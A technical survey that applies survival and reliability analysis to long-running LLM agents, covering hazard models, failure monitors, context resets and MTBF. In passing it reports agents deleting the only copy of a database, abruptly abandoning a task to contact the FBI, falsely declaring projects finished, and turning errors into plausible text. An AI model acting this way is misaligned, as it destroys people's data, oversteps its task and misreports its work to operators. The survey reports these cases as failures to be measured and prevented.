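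Replaying the same mistake many times removes such differences in difficulty. *PivotOPD* (2026) restarted agents eight times from each of 72 pivotal mistakes to test whether training had improved their recovery. One standard training method raised the recovery rate for 20 of the mistakes, lowered it for 4 and left 48 unchanged.

### Repair from outside the model

Serval's ledger experiment shows how much recovery can depend on outside information. Around step 100, Serval changed one of the model's past answers so that its count of records was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. If the recovery rate is constant, the rule of three gives it a 95% upper bound of about 1% per step.

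Serval then repeated the test on the same model, adding a short reminder of the correct count before every message. All 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps, whereas the recovery rate without the reminder had been almost zero.

A single reminder was much less effective. In a harder version, Serval brought back the irrelevant text that had broken the counter.

| Text added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a wrong count |
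|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| Correct count before every message | 0 of 20 |

In another 20 runs, the model received the correct count only once, right after its first counting error. It made an error in 15 of these runs. Of those 15, five never recovered, one recovered briefly, four recovered and later relapsed, and four stayed correct until the end. The remaining run had too few steps left to judge. In the three-state model, one reminder returns a run to the working state but does not change the impairment rate.

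These tests used one small model without reasoning and a trivial count, and the reminder always came from a program that knew the right answer. Most real work has no such program, but the evidence needed to catch a mistake is often available. In 72% of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response removed the error. This last finding is weak evidence of how often repairs work, because the study included only failed runs.

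Software can also return a run to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the agent's context and its environment, so that the agent can go back and try again with information from the failed attempt. Its reported success rates are higher than those of the methods it was compared with. But this works only for environments the software controls, so it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

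Attempts at repair can also cause new failures. If a payment confirmation is lost, an agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. A model that counts every retry as a recovery would miss these failures.

### Estimating a chain from logs

The three-state example assumes the states and rates are known, but an analyst of real runs has to estimate them. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose a method based on Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A run moves between temporary states until it reaches success or failure, where it stays.

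The method describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. It then groups similar steps, and the groups become the states, such as planning, calling a tool or waiting. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

Q_ij = (c_ij + 1)/(c_i + m + 2),

where c_ij is the number of such moves in the logs, c_i is the number of all moves out of state i, and m is the number of temporary states. The same formula gives the probabilities of moving to success or failure.

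Adding 1 to each count keeps moves that never occurred in the logs from getting a probability of zero, but it can overstate how often a reliable agent fails. Suppose an agent takes 6,000 steps without failing, 1,000 from each of six states. The formula gives it a failure rate of 1/1,008 per step, entirely because of the added 1, so the agent seems to last only about 1,000 steps on average.

With the probabilities in a matrix Q, the matrix N = (I − Q)^(−1) gives the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends. (The equivalent calculation in continuous time gives the 50 working hours and 10 impaired hours in the first table.) The probability of success within d steps is

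R(d) = e·(I − Q^d)·N·R₊,

where e picks out the starting state and R₊ contains the probability of moving directly from each state to success.

Tran-Truong and Le accept a chain only if it passes two tests. The first uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, to compare it with a chain in which the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. The second, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares the predicted and observed times to success. Both tests are necessary. On 15 artificial datasets with a longer memory, the first test rejected every simple chain, while the second rejected none. On 30 datasets generated by simple chains, the two tests together accepted every chain.

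For an agent, passing both tests is weak evidence that the simple chain is right. With six states, the chain with the longer memory has 210 more parameters, so the first test tends to favour the simple chain when there are few logs. The first test also checks for only one extra step of memory, but an error from 50 steps ago may still be in the context and cause new ones. The second test uses only successful runs, so it could miss a failure rate that rises with run age.

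Tran-Truong and Le also tried the whole method on seven artificial datasets that imitate well-known agent designs, fitting the chain to 200 runs and testing it on another 200. The predicted success curve was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points, and all seven chains passed. But Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge that these results don't show that real agents behave like Markov chains, because the artificial runs came from Markov chains. They leave tests on real logs to future work.

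One of its results, useful even without a chain, is that if runs share a hidden condition, the repeat success rate pass^r is at least R^r, where R is the success rate of a single run. Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs also uses the gap between pass^r and R^r.

### Human rescue

A person can also return an impaired run to a working state by correcting it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the previous six months, over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour agent tasks run by the company's researchers involved at least one human intervention. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged the outcomes.

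When a supervisor can intervene in a task, the success rate measures the agent and the supervisor together. Suppose agents complete 80% of tasks with help, and half of those successes involve an intervention. Alone, the agents would have completed between 40% of tasks, if every intervention was necessary, and 80%, if none was. Researchers could narrow this range by withholding help from a random sample of tasks in a sandbox.

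Under the definition of terminal failure used here, a run ends when it can't continue without outside help, which is the right rule for judging whether an agent can work alone. An operator who always has staff available can instead count these rescues as repairs, but should record them separately from the agent's own recoveries because they take up people's time.

Rescue also helps more when it comes quickly. In the three-state example, an impairment lasts two hours on average before the run recovers or ends. If a person checks every eight hours and always fixes what is wrong, the mean life rises from 60 hours to about 75. With hourly checks, it rises to about 245 hours. A failure at night may therefore end a run that the same staff would have saved during the day.

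Checking every run each hour takes a lot of work, so it would help to know which errors need a person. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it unaided. It caught 59% to 75% of the errors that agents failed to correct, depending on the model. They didn't test whether intervening on those errors would have saved the runs.

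## Gradual decline and sudden collapse

A person can rescue a run only if there are signs of trouble, and how early those signs appear depends on how the run fails. An agent's work may get slowly worse until the operator no longer accepts it. Its behaviour may change abruptly, as in the vending run where the agent stopped trading and reported its fees to the FBI. The agent may also work normally until a single fatal error, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

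| Pattern | Log before the failure | Early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | Scores trend downwards over many steps | Possible well ahead, if the score measures the right thing |
| Sudden change | Scores hold steady, then behaviour changes within a few steps | Not before the change, but perhaps before most of the damage |
| Rare fatal error | Scores hold steady up to the fatal step | None from the trend, so only a check on the action itself can help |

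### A score that drifts towards a line

In a threshold model, a run fails when some measure of its condition first crosses a threshold. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) gives the example of a labor strike, which ends when the distance between the two sides' positions first reaches zero. The measure often follows a Wiener process, which drifts at a constant average rate and fluctuates at random.

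Let x₀ be the distance from the starting score to the threshold, μ the average change per day (negative for a decline) and σ² the variance of the daily change. The time of the first crossing then has an inverse Gaussian distribution, with

mean = x₀/|μ| and variance = x₀σ²/|μ|³.

Suppose an agent's quality score starts at 100 and drops by 2 points a day on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

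| Score that counts as failure | Mean time to failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 days | 6.3 days |
| 60 | 20 days | 8.9 days |
| 40 | 30 days | 11.0 days |

Every row uses the same logs, but the strictest operator reports a mean life a third as long as the most lenient operator's. If the score instead stayed at 95 and then dropped to 20 overnight, any threshold between those values would give the same failure date. An analyst can therefore score the same logs under several thresholds and check whether the failure dates spread out, which indicates a gradual decline, or coincide, which indicates a sudden one.

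With a threshold of 60, about 8% of runs fail in the first ten days, 55% of the remaining runs fail in the next ten, and 70% of those left fail in the ten after that. The hazard then levels off. If the score improves on average, random fluctuations still push a share exp(−2x₀μ/σ²) of runs below the threshold, and the rest never fail. That share is 37% for an agent that starts 40 points above the threshold (x₀) and gains an average of 0.2 points a day (μ).

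A gradual decline doesn't always produce a rising hazard, because the threshold may differ from run to run. Suppose quality drops by exactly 2 points a day, and the drop that customers tolerate varies between shops, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 points. A shop survives to day t if its customers tolerate a drop of more than 2t points, so

S(t) = exp(−2t/40) = exp(−0.05t).

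The hazard is a constant 0.05 per day, even though every agent declines steadily. Agents that never decline but have fatal errors at a rate of 0.05 per day would have the same distribution of failure times. *On competing risk and degradation processes* covers the harder case, in which the decline also fluctuates randomly.

### Combining a score with a failure time

Failure times may not distinguish gradual decline from sudden collapse, so it helps to record a score during the run. Lee and Whitmore call such a score a marker process, because it tracks a condition that nobody can observe directly. In AIDS research, for example, the count of a type of immune cell is a marker of a patient's health. A joint model estimates the marker's path and the time of failure together.

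Fitting a trend line to the scores alone can mislead, because the runs with the lowest scores drop out. In the example with a threshold of 60, every run loses 2 points a day on average, but the average score of the runs still going eventually levels off at about 76. A joint model accounts for the runs that dropped out. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) models human health as a Wiener process because such a process can go up as well as down. This also suits agents that recover from errors.

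A good score for an agent would be its current chance of eventually succeeding. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated this chance by restarting agents from intermediate points in 107 failed software repairs. The study also asked four leading language models to identify the first mistake in each failed run. At 66% of the steps the models picked, the chance of success didn't drop, and they named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. Reading a log is therefore an unreliable way to date a collapse. Restarting the agent works better but needs an environment that software can restore to an earlier state.

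### Detecting a change as it happens

Change-point detection looks for the moment when a series of measurements stops behaving as it did before. A standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up small signs of trouble:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − a).

Here z_t measures how unusual step t is compared with healthy runs, in standard deviations, and a is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total C exceeds a limit. If the allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 5, a single step with z = 4 adds 3.5 and doesn't trigger an alarm. A lasting shift to z = 1.5 adds 1 per step and triggers an alarm after about five steps. Lowering the limit shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) says that the monitor may need to judge each step against what is normal given the steps before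 it, because steps aren't independent.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a CUSUM monitor that learns only from healthy runs. On runs with injected faults, it caught 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. The monitor also had to be recalibrated for each model. When calibrated on a Qwen model and used on a Llama model, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs.

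Many failures leave little time for a warning. In a collection of 771 failed runs from another project, 61% ended within three steps of the fault's onset. Dubey's monitor caught fewer than 5% of these failures when set to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of a model's uncertainty had limited use in predicting failure early in long research tasks, partly because agents switch to a different line of inquiry.

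Training on failed runs can provide earlier warnings. *PrefixGuard* (2026) learns from how past runs ended, and it warned of failure earlier than the simpler methods it was compared with, whose alerts came just before the end. It can be trained to predict failure within a few steps or at any later point. The longer range gives more notice but less information about when the failure will come.

For rare fatal errors, checking the result is more promising than watching for a trend. Dubey's simplest check recalculated an agent's stated total from the tool results it had received. This check caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of those healthy runs.

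### Partial credit on 396 tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, looked for decline and collapse in 23,392 runs by ten open models. The 396 tasks covered software, web research and document processing, and were grouped into four ranges by how long they take a human. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, apart from a few missing runs. Every task had three to six weighted subtasks, and an agent's score was the total weight of the subtasks it completed correctly.

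| Work | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The difference between software and document tasks may come from the number of steps. According to Khanal and colleagues, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

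The table compares different tasks, so it can't show whether an agent's work got worse during a run. The long tasks also seem to have been harder from the start, since GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even one subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues interpret this increase as one error leading to another, but a run that ends before the first subtask is complete has had little time to decline.

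They also claim that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. Their examples include Qwen3 30B, which completed 76% of short tasks. If 30-to-120-minute tasks take about four times as many steps, a constant hazard predicts that it would complete 0.76⁴, or 33%, of them, but it completed 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts, which suggests the opposite. Frailty could explain that, so these results don't establish how the hazard changes.

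### A meltdown detector that misses loops

Khanal and colleagues define a meltdown as a change from coherent progress to incoherent behaviour, such as repeating the same tool calls or inventing their results. Their detector calculates the entropy of the last five tool calls,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i. It flags a run at the first step where H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. They describe the second condition as a spike, but they set the required jump to zero, so any increase is enough.

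| Last five tool calls | Entropy | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 bits | No |
| Two tools, used 3 and 2 times | 0.97 bits | No |
| Three tools, used 2, 2 and 1 times | 1.52 bits | No |
| Four tools, one used twice | 1.92 bits | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 bits | Yes |

The detector flags an agent only if it uses at least four different tools in five calls. An agent stuck on one tool has an entropy of zero, so the detector misses it, although the paper calls this pattern a meltdown. The paper's example of disorganised tool use (read, write, read, search, read, write) also stays below the threshold. But a coding agent doing normal work reaches 1.92 bits when it lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the file again.

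The test software also ended any run that made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, so it cut many exact loops short whether or not the detector flagged them. Khanal and colleagues left a comparison with hand-labelled meltdowns to future work, so it isn't known how many flagged runs were really meltdowns.

The two models with the best scores on the longest tasks also had the highest rates of flagged runs.

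| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4% | 10% | 5% | 19% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4% | 7% | 4% | 13% |

Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider variety of tools, and the detector measures that variety.

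The detector also has more chances to raise a flag in longer runs. It needs two consecutive five-call windows, so the first possible flag is at step 10. A typical successful repair of a short software bug takes only four to six steps, too few to be flagged. A 12-step run has three chances, and a 20-step run has 11. If each chance had an independent 1.5% risk of a false flag, the detector would flag about 4% of the 12-step runs and 15% of the 20-step runs, with no change in the agents' behaviour.

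The number of windows probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since DeepSeek V3's rate halved between the second and third ranges even though runs should generally be longer in the third. Researchers could settle the question by calculating the hazard of a first flag at each step.

### Notes that didn't help

The second scaffold let agents save notes, which the software added to the model's instructions at every step. On tasks over 30 minutes, no model scored higher with this memory than without it. Kimi K2.5 dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B from 0.71 to 0.58. Khanal and colleagues count six models as worse and four as unchanged, though they treat a drop of 0.03 as harmful for two models and neutral for a third.

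They attribute the losses to the steps and context that the notes used up. Their limits of 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens per run may have made this worse, because rereading the notes at every step uses up the token budget sooner. The result is good evidence against a simple notepad in runs of this size, but we can infer little from it about an agent that works for days, whose history would no longer fit in its context without some kind of memory.

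### A slope or a cliff

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accuracy on repetitive tasks falls smoothly or suddenly. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, replaced each letter in a string with the next one, added long numbers, or multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models had no tools, and an answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

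A constant error rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short problems and then dropped faster than an exponential curve. Four different formulas for the drop fitted about equally well, so its exact form is unknown. Its location is clearer, with accuracy falling to 50% at lengths between 7 and 344 items, depending on the model and task.

Hou and colleagues call this an "accuracy cliff", but the fall is spread over a fairly wide range of items. When the curves are scaled so that accuracy reaches 50% at 100 items, the fall from 80% to 20% takes 61 to 155 items, depending on the model and task. The same fall would take 200 items at a constant error rate and almost none at a true cliff. These widths correspond to Weibull curves with a shape k between about 1.3 and 3.

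Even a sharp drop in such a curve wouldn't mean that the model collapsed partway through its answer, because one wrong letter in 300 is enough to fail. Each length was also tested on separate problems, with ten problems in each prompt, so longer problems made the whole reply longer. In the formula Hou and colleagues prefer, the error rate depends on the problem's total length and is the same for the first item as for the last.

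Splitting the work raised the length at which accuracy collapsed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the strings in two parts and then combined the results, the length at which its accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 to 136. With three parts, it rose to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost some of this benefit because it made mistakes when combining the parts.

Other studies find that long outputs are harder than a constant error rate predicts. *LongProc* (2025) found more errors per entry in longer outputs on most of its tasks, though Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the constant-rate prediction on two of them. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that every model it tested copied text less accurately as the text got longer, especially if it contained many repeated passages. In Mittal's study, eight of the 36 combinations of model and task had a cliff. Qwen2.5-72B followed chains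 of two and four links perfectly but collapsed at 16, so a test that stopped at four links would have given no warning of the collapse.

### Drift over days of operation

All of these tests are much shorter than a deployment that lasts for days. *Agent Drift* (2026) claims that behaviour could degrade in nearly half of long-running agents and projects a 42% drop in task success, but these figures come from a simulation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes another simulation by Lam and colleagues, which models drift as a random process similar to the Wiener process. The simulated behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but the survey describes this number as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

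A simulation that assumes drift can show its effects, but not whether real agents drift. An operator could measure drift by copying a long-running agent's state once a day and giving each copy the same short test. The test's difficulty wouldn't change, so a steady fall in scores would indicate gradual decline and a single drop would indicate a sudden change. Using copies would also keep the test out of the working agent's context.

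## Resetting the context: when a fresh start helps

If an agent gets worse because its context has filled up with old messages and mistakes, the operator can clear the context and start again. The new agent then has to continue from whatever record the old one left. Restarting helps only if the old context was doing more harm than the loss of information will do.

### What a reset keeps

Some methods remove only part of the context. He (2026), in *Context engineering*, describes three that Anthropic offers to developers.

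| Method | What happens | Default trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing tool results | A short placeholder replaces old results, such as the text of a file, but the record of each call stays | 100,000 tokens |
| Compaction | A summary replaces the whole conversation | 150,000 tokens |
| Memory | The agent writes notes to files outside the context and reads them later | The agent decides |

In He's example, an agent reads eight scientific reviews of about 41,000 tokens each. Clearing old results is fairly safe here because the agent can open a review again. A summary is "lossy by design", and a detail it leaves out may matter later.

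A full reset empties the context and starts a fresh agent, which receives a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. In March 2026, Anthropic explained that it had needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't solve this, but resets did. They also used more tokens and added delay and complexity.

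In survival terms, wrapping up early in this way is a failure whose hazard rises near the context limit, so any reset well before the limit should prevent it. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this tendency, and Anthropic ran it in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". These are engineers' accounts, not controlled trials, but they suggest that operators should retest resets whenever they change models.

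Handovers can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the agents to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. It reports that some agents ran out of context halfway through a feature and left broken, undocumented code, while others saw how much was already built and wrongly declared the project finished. To address this, Anthropic had one agent write a task list, then had each session build one feature and leave files for the next. Anthropic's newer system also keeps a full log of events outside the context, so a fresh agent can look up what the handover left out.

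### Many short runs instead of a long one

A renewal process is a series of lifetimes that each start from scratch, independently of the ones before. A run with resets is a renewal process if every reset returns it to age zero, with the hazard of a new run.

Suppose the work consists of n segments of length τ, and each handover has a probability q of ending the run. The run has to survive n segments and n − 1 handovers, so the probability of finishing is

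S(τ)^n × (1 − q)^(n−1).

If survival follows a Weibull curve and handovers never fail, the cumulative hazard over all segments is n(τ/s)^k. The total work is W = nτ, so this equals

n^(1−k) × (W/s)^k.

The second factor is the cumulative hazard without resets. Resets therefore divide the cumulative hazard by n if k = 2, leave it unchanged if k = 1, and increase it if k is below 1. The table shows the probability of completing 40 hours of work when the scale parameter is 10 hours, resets occur every 2 hours, and handovers are perfect.

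| Weibull shape | No resets | Resets every 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | about 1 in 9 million | 45% |
| k = 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| k = 0.6 | 10% | 0.05% |

If 5% of handovers fail, only 38% of runs get through all 19. The 45% in the top row then drops to 17%, and the 1.8% in the middle row to 0.7%.

The top row also assumes that a reset removes everything that makes an old run risky. But a reset doesn't repair damaged files, cancel mistaken orders, or remove errors that the old agent copied into its handover file. Suppose k = 2, with half of the cumulative hazard coming from the context and half from the environment. Resets every 2 hours reduce the context's share from 8 to 0.4 but leave the environment's share at 8. The chance of finishing is then about 1 in 4,400, which is much higher than without resets but far below 45%.

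### How often to reset

Frequent resets keep each segment young but add handovers. To find the best interval, let c = −ln(1 − q), which is the cumulative hazard that one handover adds. Over a long period of work, the average hazard per hour is

[(τ/s)^k + c]/τ.

Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives (k − 1)(τ/s)^k = c, so for k above 1 the best interval is

τ = s × (c/(k − 1))^(1/k).

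With a scale of 10 hours, k = 2 and q = 5%, c is 0.051 and the best interval is about 2.3 hours. At that interval, about 17% of runs complete 40 hours of work. Resetting every hour or every five hours lowers this to about 9%.

If 20% of handovers fail, the best interval is 4.7 hours, and only about 3% of runs finish. An operator may therefore gain more from improving handovers than from adjusting the schedule. If k is 1 or less and handovers sometimes fail, the average hazard keeps falling as the interval gets longer, so the best policy is never to reset on a schedule.

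The formula needs a value for k, which takes dozens of observed failures to estimate with any precision. It may be easier to try a few reset intervals and compare how many runs finish with each.

### Whether a falling hazard rules out resets

One argument against resets is based on Hamilton's Weibull fits. If k is below 1, a run that has survived for a while is less likely to fail soon than a new one. Replacing it with a fresh agent, or dividing a long plan among several fresh agents, loses that advantage. The bottom row of the table shows how large the loss would be.

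The argument is correct if each run really becomes safer as it goes on, but the hazard can also fall because of frailty. In that case, the formula S(τ)^n is wrong, because the segments of a run share the same task and so are not independent.

With k = 0.6, 68% of runs survive the first two hours. If the hazard is constant within each task, the survivors are mostly runs with easier tasks, and a reset doesn't change the task. About 82% of these survivors last the next two hours with or without a reset, compared with the 68% that the formula gives for every later segment. With perfect handovers, 10% of runs complete the 40 hours, with or without resets.

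A reset can change frailty that comes from a run's early decisions, because a fresh agent may decide differently. In the earlier example, half of the runs have a hazard of 0.01 per hour and half have 0.2, and 34% complete 40 hours without resets. If the hazard comes from the task, resets every two hours leave this at 34%. If each reset draws a new hazard at random, only 2% finish, because every run repeatedly risks drawing the higher hazard. Real handovers probably fall between these cases, since the files preserve some early decisions, such as the choice of database.

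METR's success curve can't show whether a fresh start helps, because it doesn't reveal the hazard within each task. The next table covers the three earlier agents in Zhao's model, which share a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.8. The calculation divides a task of 40 human hours into 20 equal segments with perfect handovers, and assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that runs longer.

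| Hazard within each task | Success without resets | Success with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.8) | 25% | 15% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 25% | 25% |
| Rises (k = 2) | 25% | 52% |

An operator who knows only the success curve therefore can't tell whether resets would double the success rate or cut it by two-fifths.

### Two experiments with shortened histories

Two studies shortened the model's history and got opposite results. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3 12B see only the most recent turns of their running-total task. The shorter this sliding window, the longer the model stayed accurate. They attribute the gain to the model seeing fewer of its own past errors. A majority vote over several answers at each turn barely helped.

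On every task except the chain of links, Mittal gave models either the whole history or a shortened history plus a record of the current state carried over from earlier steps. Models did better with the whole history at every task length.

| History | Change in log-odds of success per doubling of steps | Drop in odds from 2 to 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.44 | about 6-fold |
| Shortened, with carried state | −0.69 | about 16-fold |

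Mittal reports that the difference between the slopes is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶) and warns that cutting the context to save money will probably backfire.

The tasks differ in how much of the history the model needs. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the last total contains everything that matters from earlier turns. A model could in principle use older turns to recalculate a wrong total, but models that answered without reasoning couldn't handle more than about six numbers at once, so a short window removed little that they could have used. One of Mittal's tasks required the model to track several account balances, and a mistake in the balances carried forward would be hard to correct once the original instructions were gone.

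The tasks also differ in length. Mittal's had at most 32 steps, so the history had little time to start hurting performance, while Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of past errors at turn 100. In the renewal model, shortening the history at every step is like resetting at every step. If each reset carries a 1% risk of losing something essential, 28% of 32-step runs go wrong for this reason alone. On short tasks, that risk may outweigh any benefit from a cleaner context.

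This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it, and the two used different models and measures. Researchers could test it by repeating Mittal's experiment with a program keeping the carried state correct. If the steeper decline disappears, the damage comes from errors in the handover. This is plausible because Serval found that reminding a model of the correct count restored its counting.

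Removing text can also change how a model approaches a task. Sinha and colleagues deleted the written reasoning from earlier turns, and models that had been reasoning only because of the prompt stopped reasoning altogether. They may have been imitating the bare answers left in the context. An agent whose handover file contains only results might similarly stop checking its work.

### Software rejuvenation

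Engineers have restarted ageing software on a schedule for decades. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) proposed stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. Its examples included a system at AT&T that collected billing data. A server could restart when it was least busy, and a long calculation could restart from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its progress).

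A program's surroundings can deteriorate even though its code doesn't, for instance when it keeps reserving memory and never releases it. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves for one model that the failure rate levels off without such leaks and rises as they accumulate. Errors that accumulate in an agent's context could similarly raise its failure rate.

*Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, by Dohi, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi, works out when to restart a program if a planned restart is quicker and cheaper than a repair. In their model, a healthy program must enter a degraded state, which the operator can observe, before it can fail. If the failure rate rises with time spent in the degraded state, there may be a best time to restart. If the rate is constant or falls, the operator should restart either as soon as the program degrades or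 never.

Restarting an agent at a sign of trouble can help even when restarting on a schedule doesn't. A run that repeats the same failed call is in a worse state than a new run, whatever the average hazard for runs of its age. The operator needs a reliable sign, because each false alarm causes an unnecessary handover.

Garg, Huang and colleagues combined restarts with checkpoints in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*. For the same mean time to failure, restarts helped more when the Weibull shape parameter was higher. Their method saves the program's own memory and cleans up the operating system around it, where the ageing happens. An agent's errors, however, may be in the context that a checkpoint would save, so restoring the full transcript would bring them back.

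Checkpoints are useful even when an agent's risk of failure doesn't depend on how long it has been running. Suppose failures have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and an agent that fails can try again. If it has to start over each time, 40 hours of work take 536 hours on average. If it saves its progress every two hours and returns to the last checkpoint, the same work takes about 44 hours. This second figure assumes that saving and restarting take no time, that someone notices each failure at once, and that the saved work is sound. Saving progress doesn't require clearing the context, so an operator can save checkpoints without interrupting a run that is going well.

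## Mean time between failures, bathtub curves and reliability growth

An agent that returns to a checkpoint after each failure and carries on is what engineers call a repairable system. They usually describe such a system by its mean time between failures (MTBF), which is its total working time divided by the number of failures. If the first failure ends the run for good, they use the mean time to failure (MTTF), which is the area under the whole survival curve. Availability, the share of time a system is working, also takes account of repairs:

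availability = MTBF/(MTBF + mean repair time).

Suppose an agent fails on average once every 100 hours of operation. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that an agent needs 1 to 2.5 seconds to work around a failed tool, because the model has to notice the problem and choose another tool. If each repair takes 2.5 seconds, availability is 99.9993%. If each failure instead lasts eight hours because nobody is watching at night, availability drops to 92.6%.

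An agent can be highly available and still fail often. One that fails every hour and recovers in 2.5 seconds is available 99.93% of the time, but any of its 24 daily failures could send a payment to the wrong person. Availability and MTBF both leave out failures that nobody notices. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes eight weeks of incidents in a continuously running agent service, where errors from other software leaked into the agent's context and the agent turned them into plausible text. An operator who relied on the service's alarms would have overestimated its MTBF.

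### What the mean leaves out

The runs in this table all have an MTTF of 100 hours. The figures follow from the Weibull formula.

| Hazard | Fail in the first 10 hours | Median life | Reach 100 hours | Reach 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.5) | 36% | 24 hours | 24% | 9% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 10% | 69 hours | 37% | 5% |
| Rises (k = 2) | 1% | 94 hours | 46% | under 0.1% |

The rule that 37% of runs last to the mean time to failure holds only when the hazard is constant. If the hazard falls over time, the mean overstates the life of a typical run by even more.

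A long MTBF can come from short runs. If 1,000 agents work for an hour each and one fails, the MTBF is about 1,000 hours, although no agent has worked for more than one hour. The figure applies beyond the first hour only if the hazard is constant.

### The age of a run and the age of a service

A service that repairs or replaces its agents has a failure rate over calendar time as well as a hazard for each run, and one can rise while the other falls.

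Suppose each run has a rising hazard and lasts 100 hours on average, and the operator starts a fresh agent after every failure. The service's failure rate eventually settles at one failure per 100 agent-hours, because the agents running at any given time are a mixture of old and new. The flat rate doesn't show that individual runs become more likely to fail as they age. Now suppose runs have a constant hazard and developers fix a login problem in February. Failures become rarer after the fix, but an old run is still as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one.

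If the gaps between a service's failures are 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours, the service seems to be improving, but if the same gaps occur in reverse order, it seems to be getting worse. The MTBF is 37.5 hours in both cases, and the Kaplan-Meier curve fitted to the gaps is also the same, because neither calculation takes order into account. An analyst should therefore plot the cumulative number of failures against the date before calculating any average.

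### The bathtub curve

Engineers often draw the hazard of a manufactured product as a bathtub. It is high at first, as defective units fail, then low and flat, and finally rises as parts wear out. An agent could produce the same shape if it sometimes misreads its instructions at the start, makes random errors throughout, and gets worse as old text accumulates in its context. With a separate term for each cause, the hazard per hour might be

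h(t) = 0.08·exp(−t) + 0.01 + 0.0002·t.

This hazard starts at 0.09, reaches its minimum of about 0.011 around hour six, and climbs back to 0.02 by hour 50. If handovers are perfect, an operator who restarts runs to avoid wear-out gets the lowest average hazard by restarting about every 28 hours. Restarting at hour six gives a higher average because each new run goes through the high early hazard again.

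No published study appears to have measured a full bathtub curve for AI agents. The closest result comes from the marshmallow experiment in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, where claims by two small models peaked early and rose again from about step 14 of 20. The reasons agents gave for claiming also shifted over time, from impulse to fatigue, but according to the paper, these are only the agents' own accounts of their decisions.

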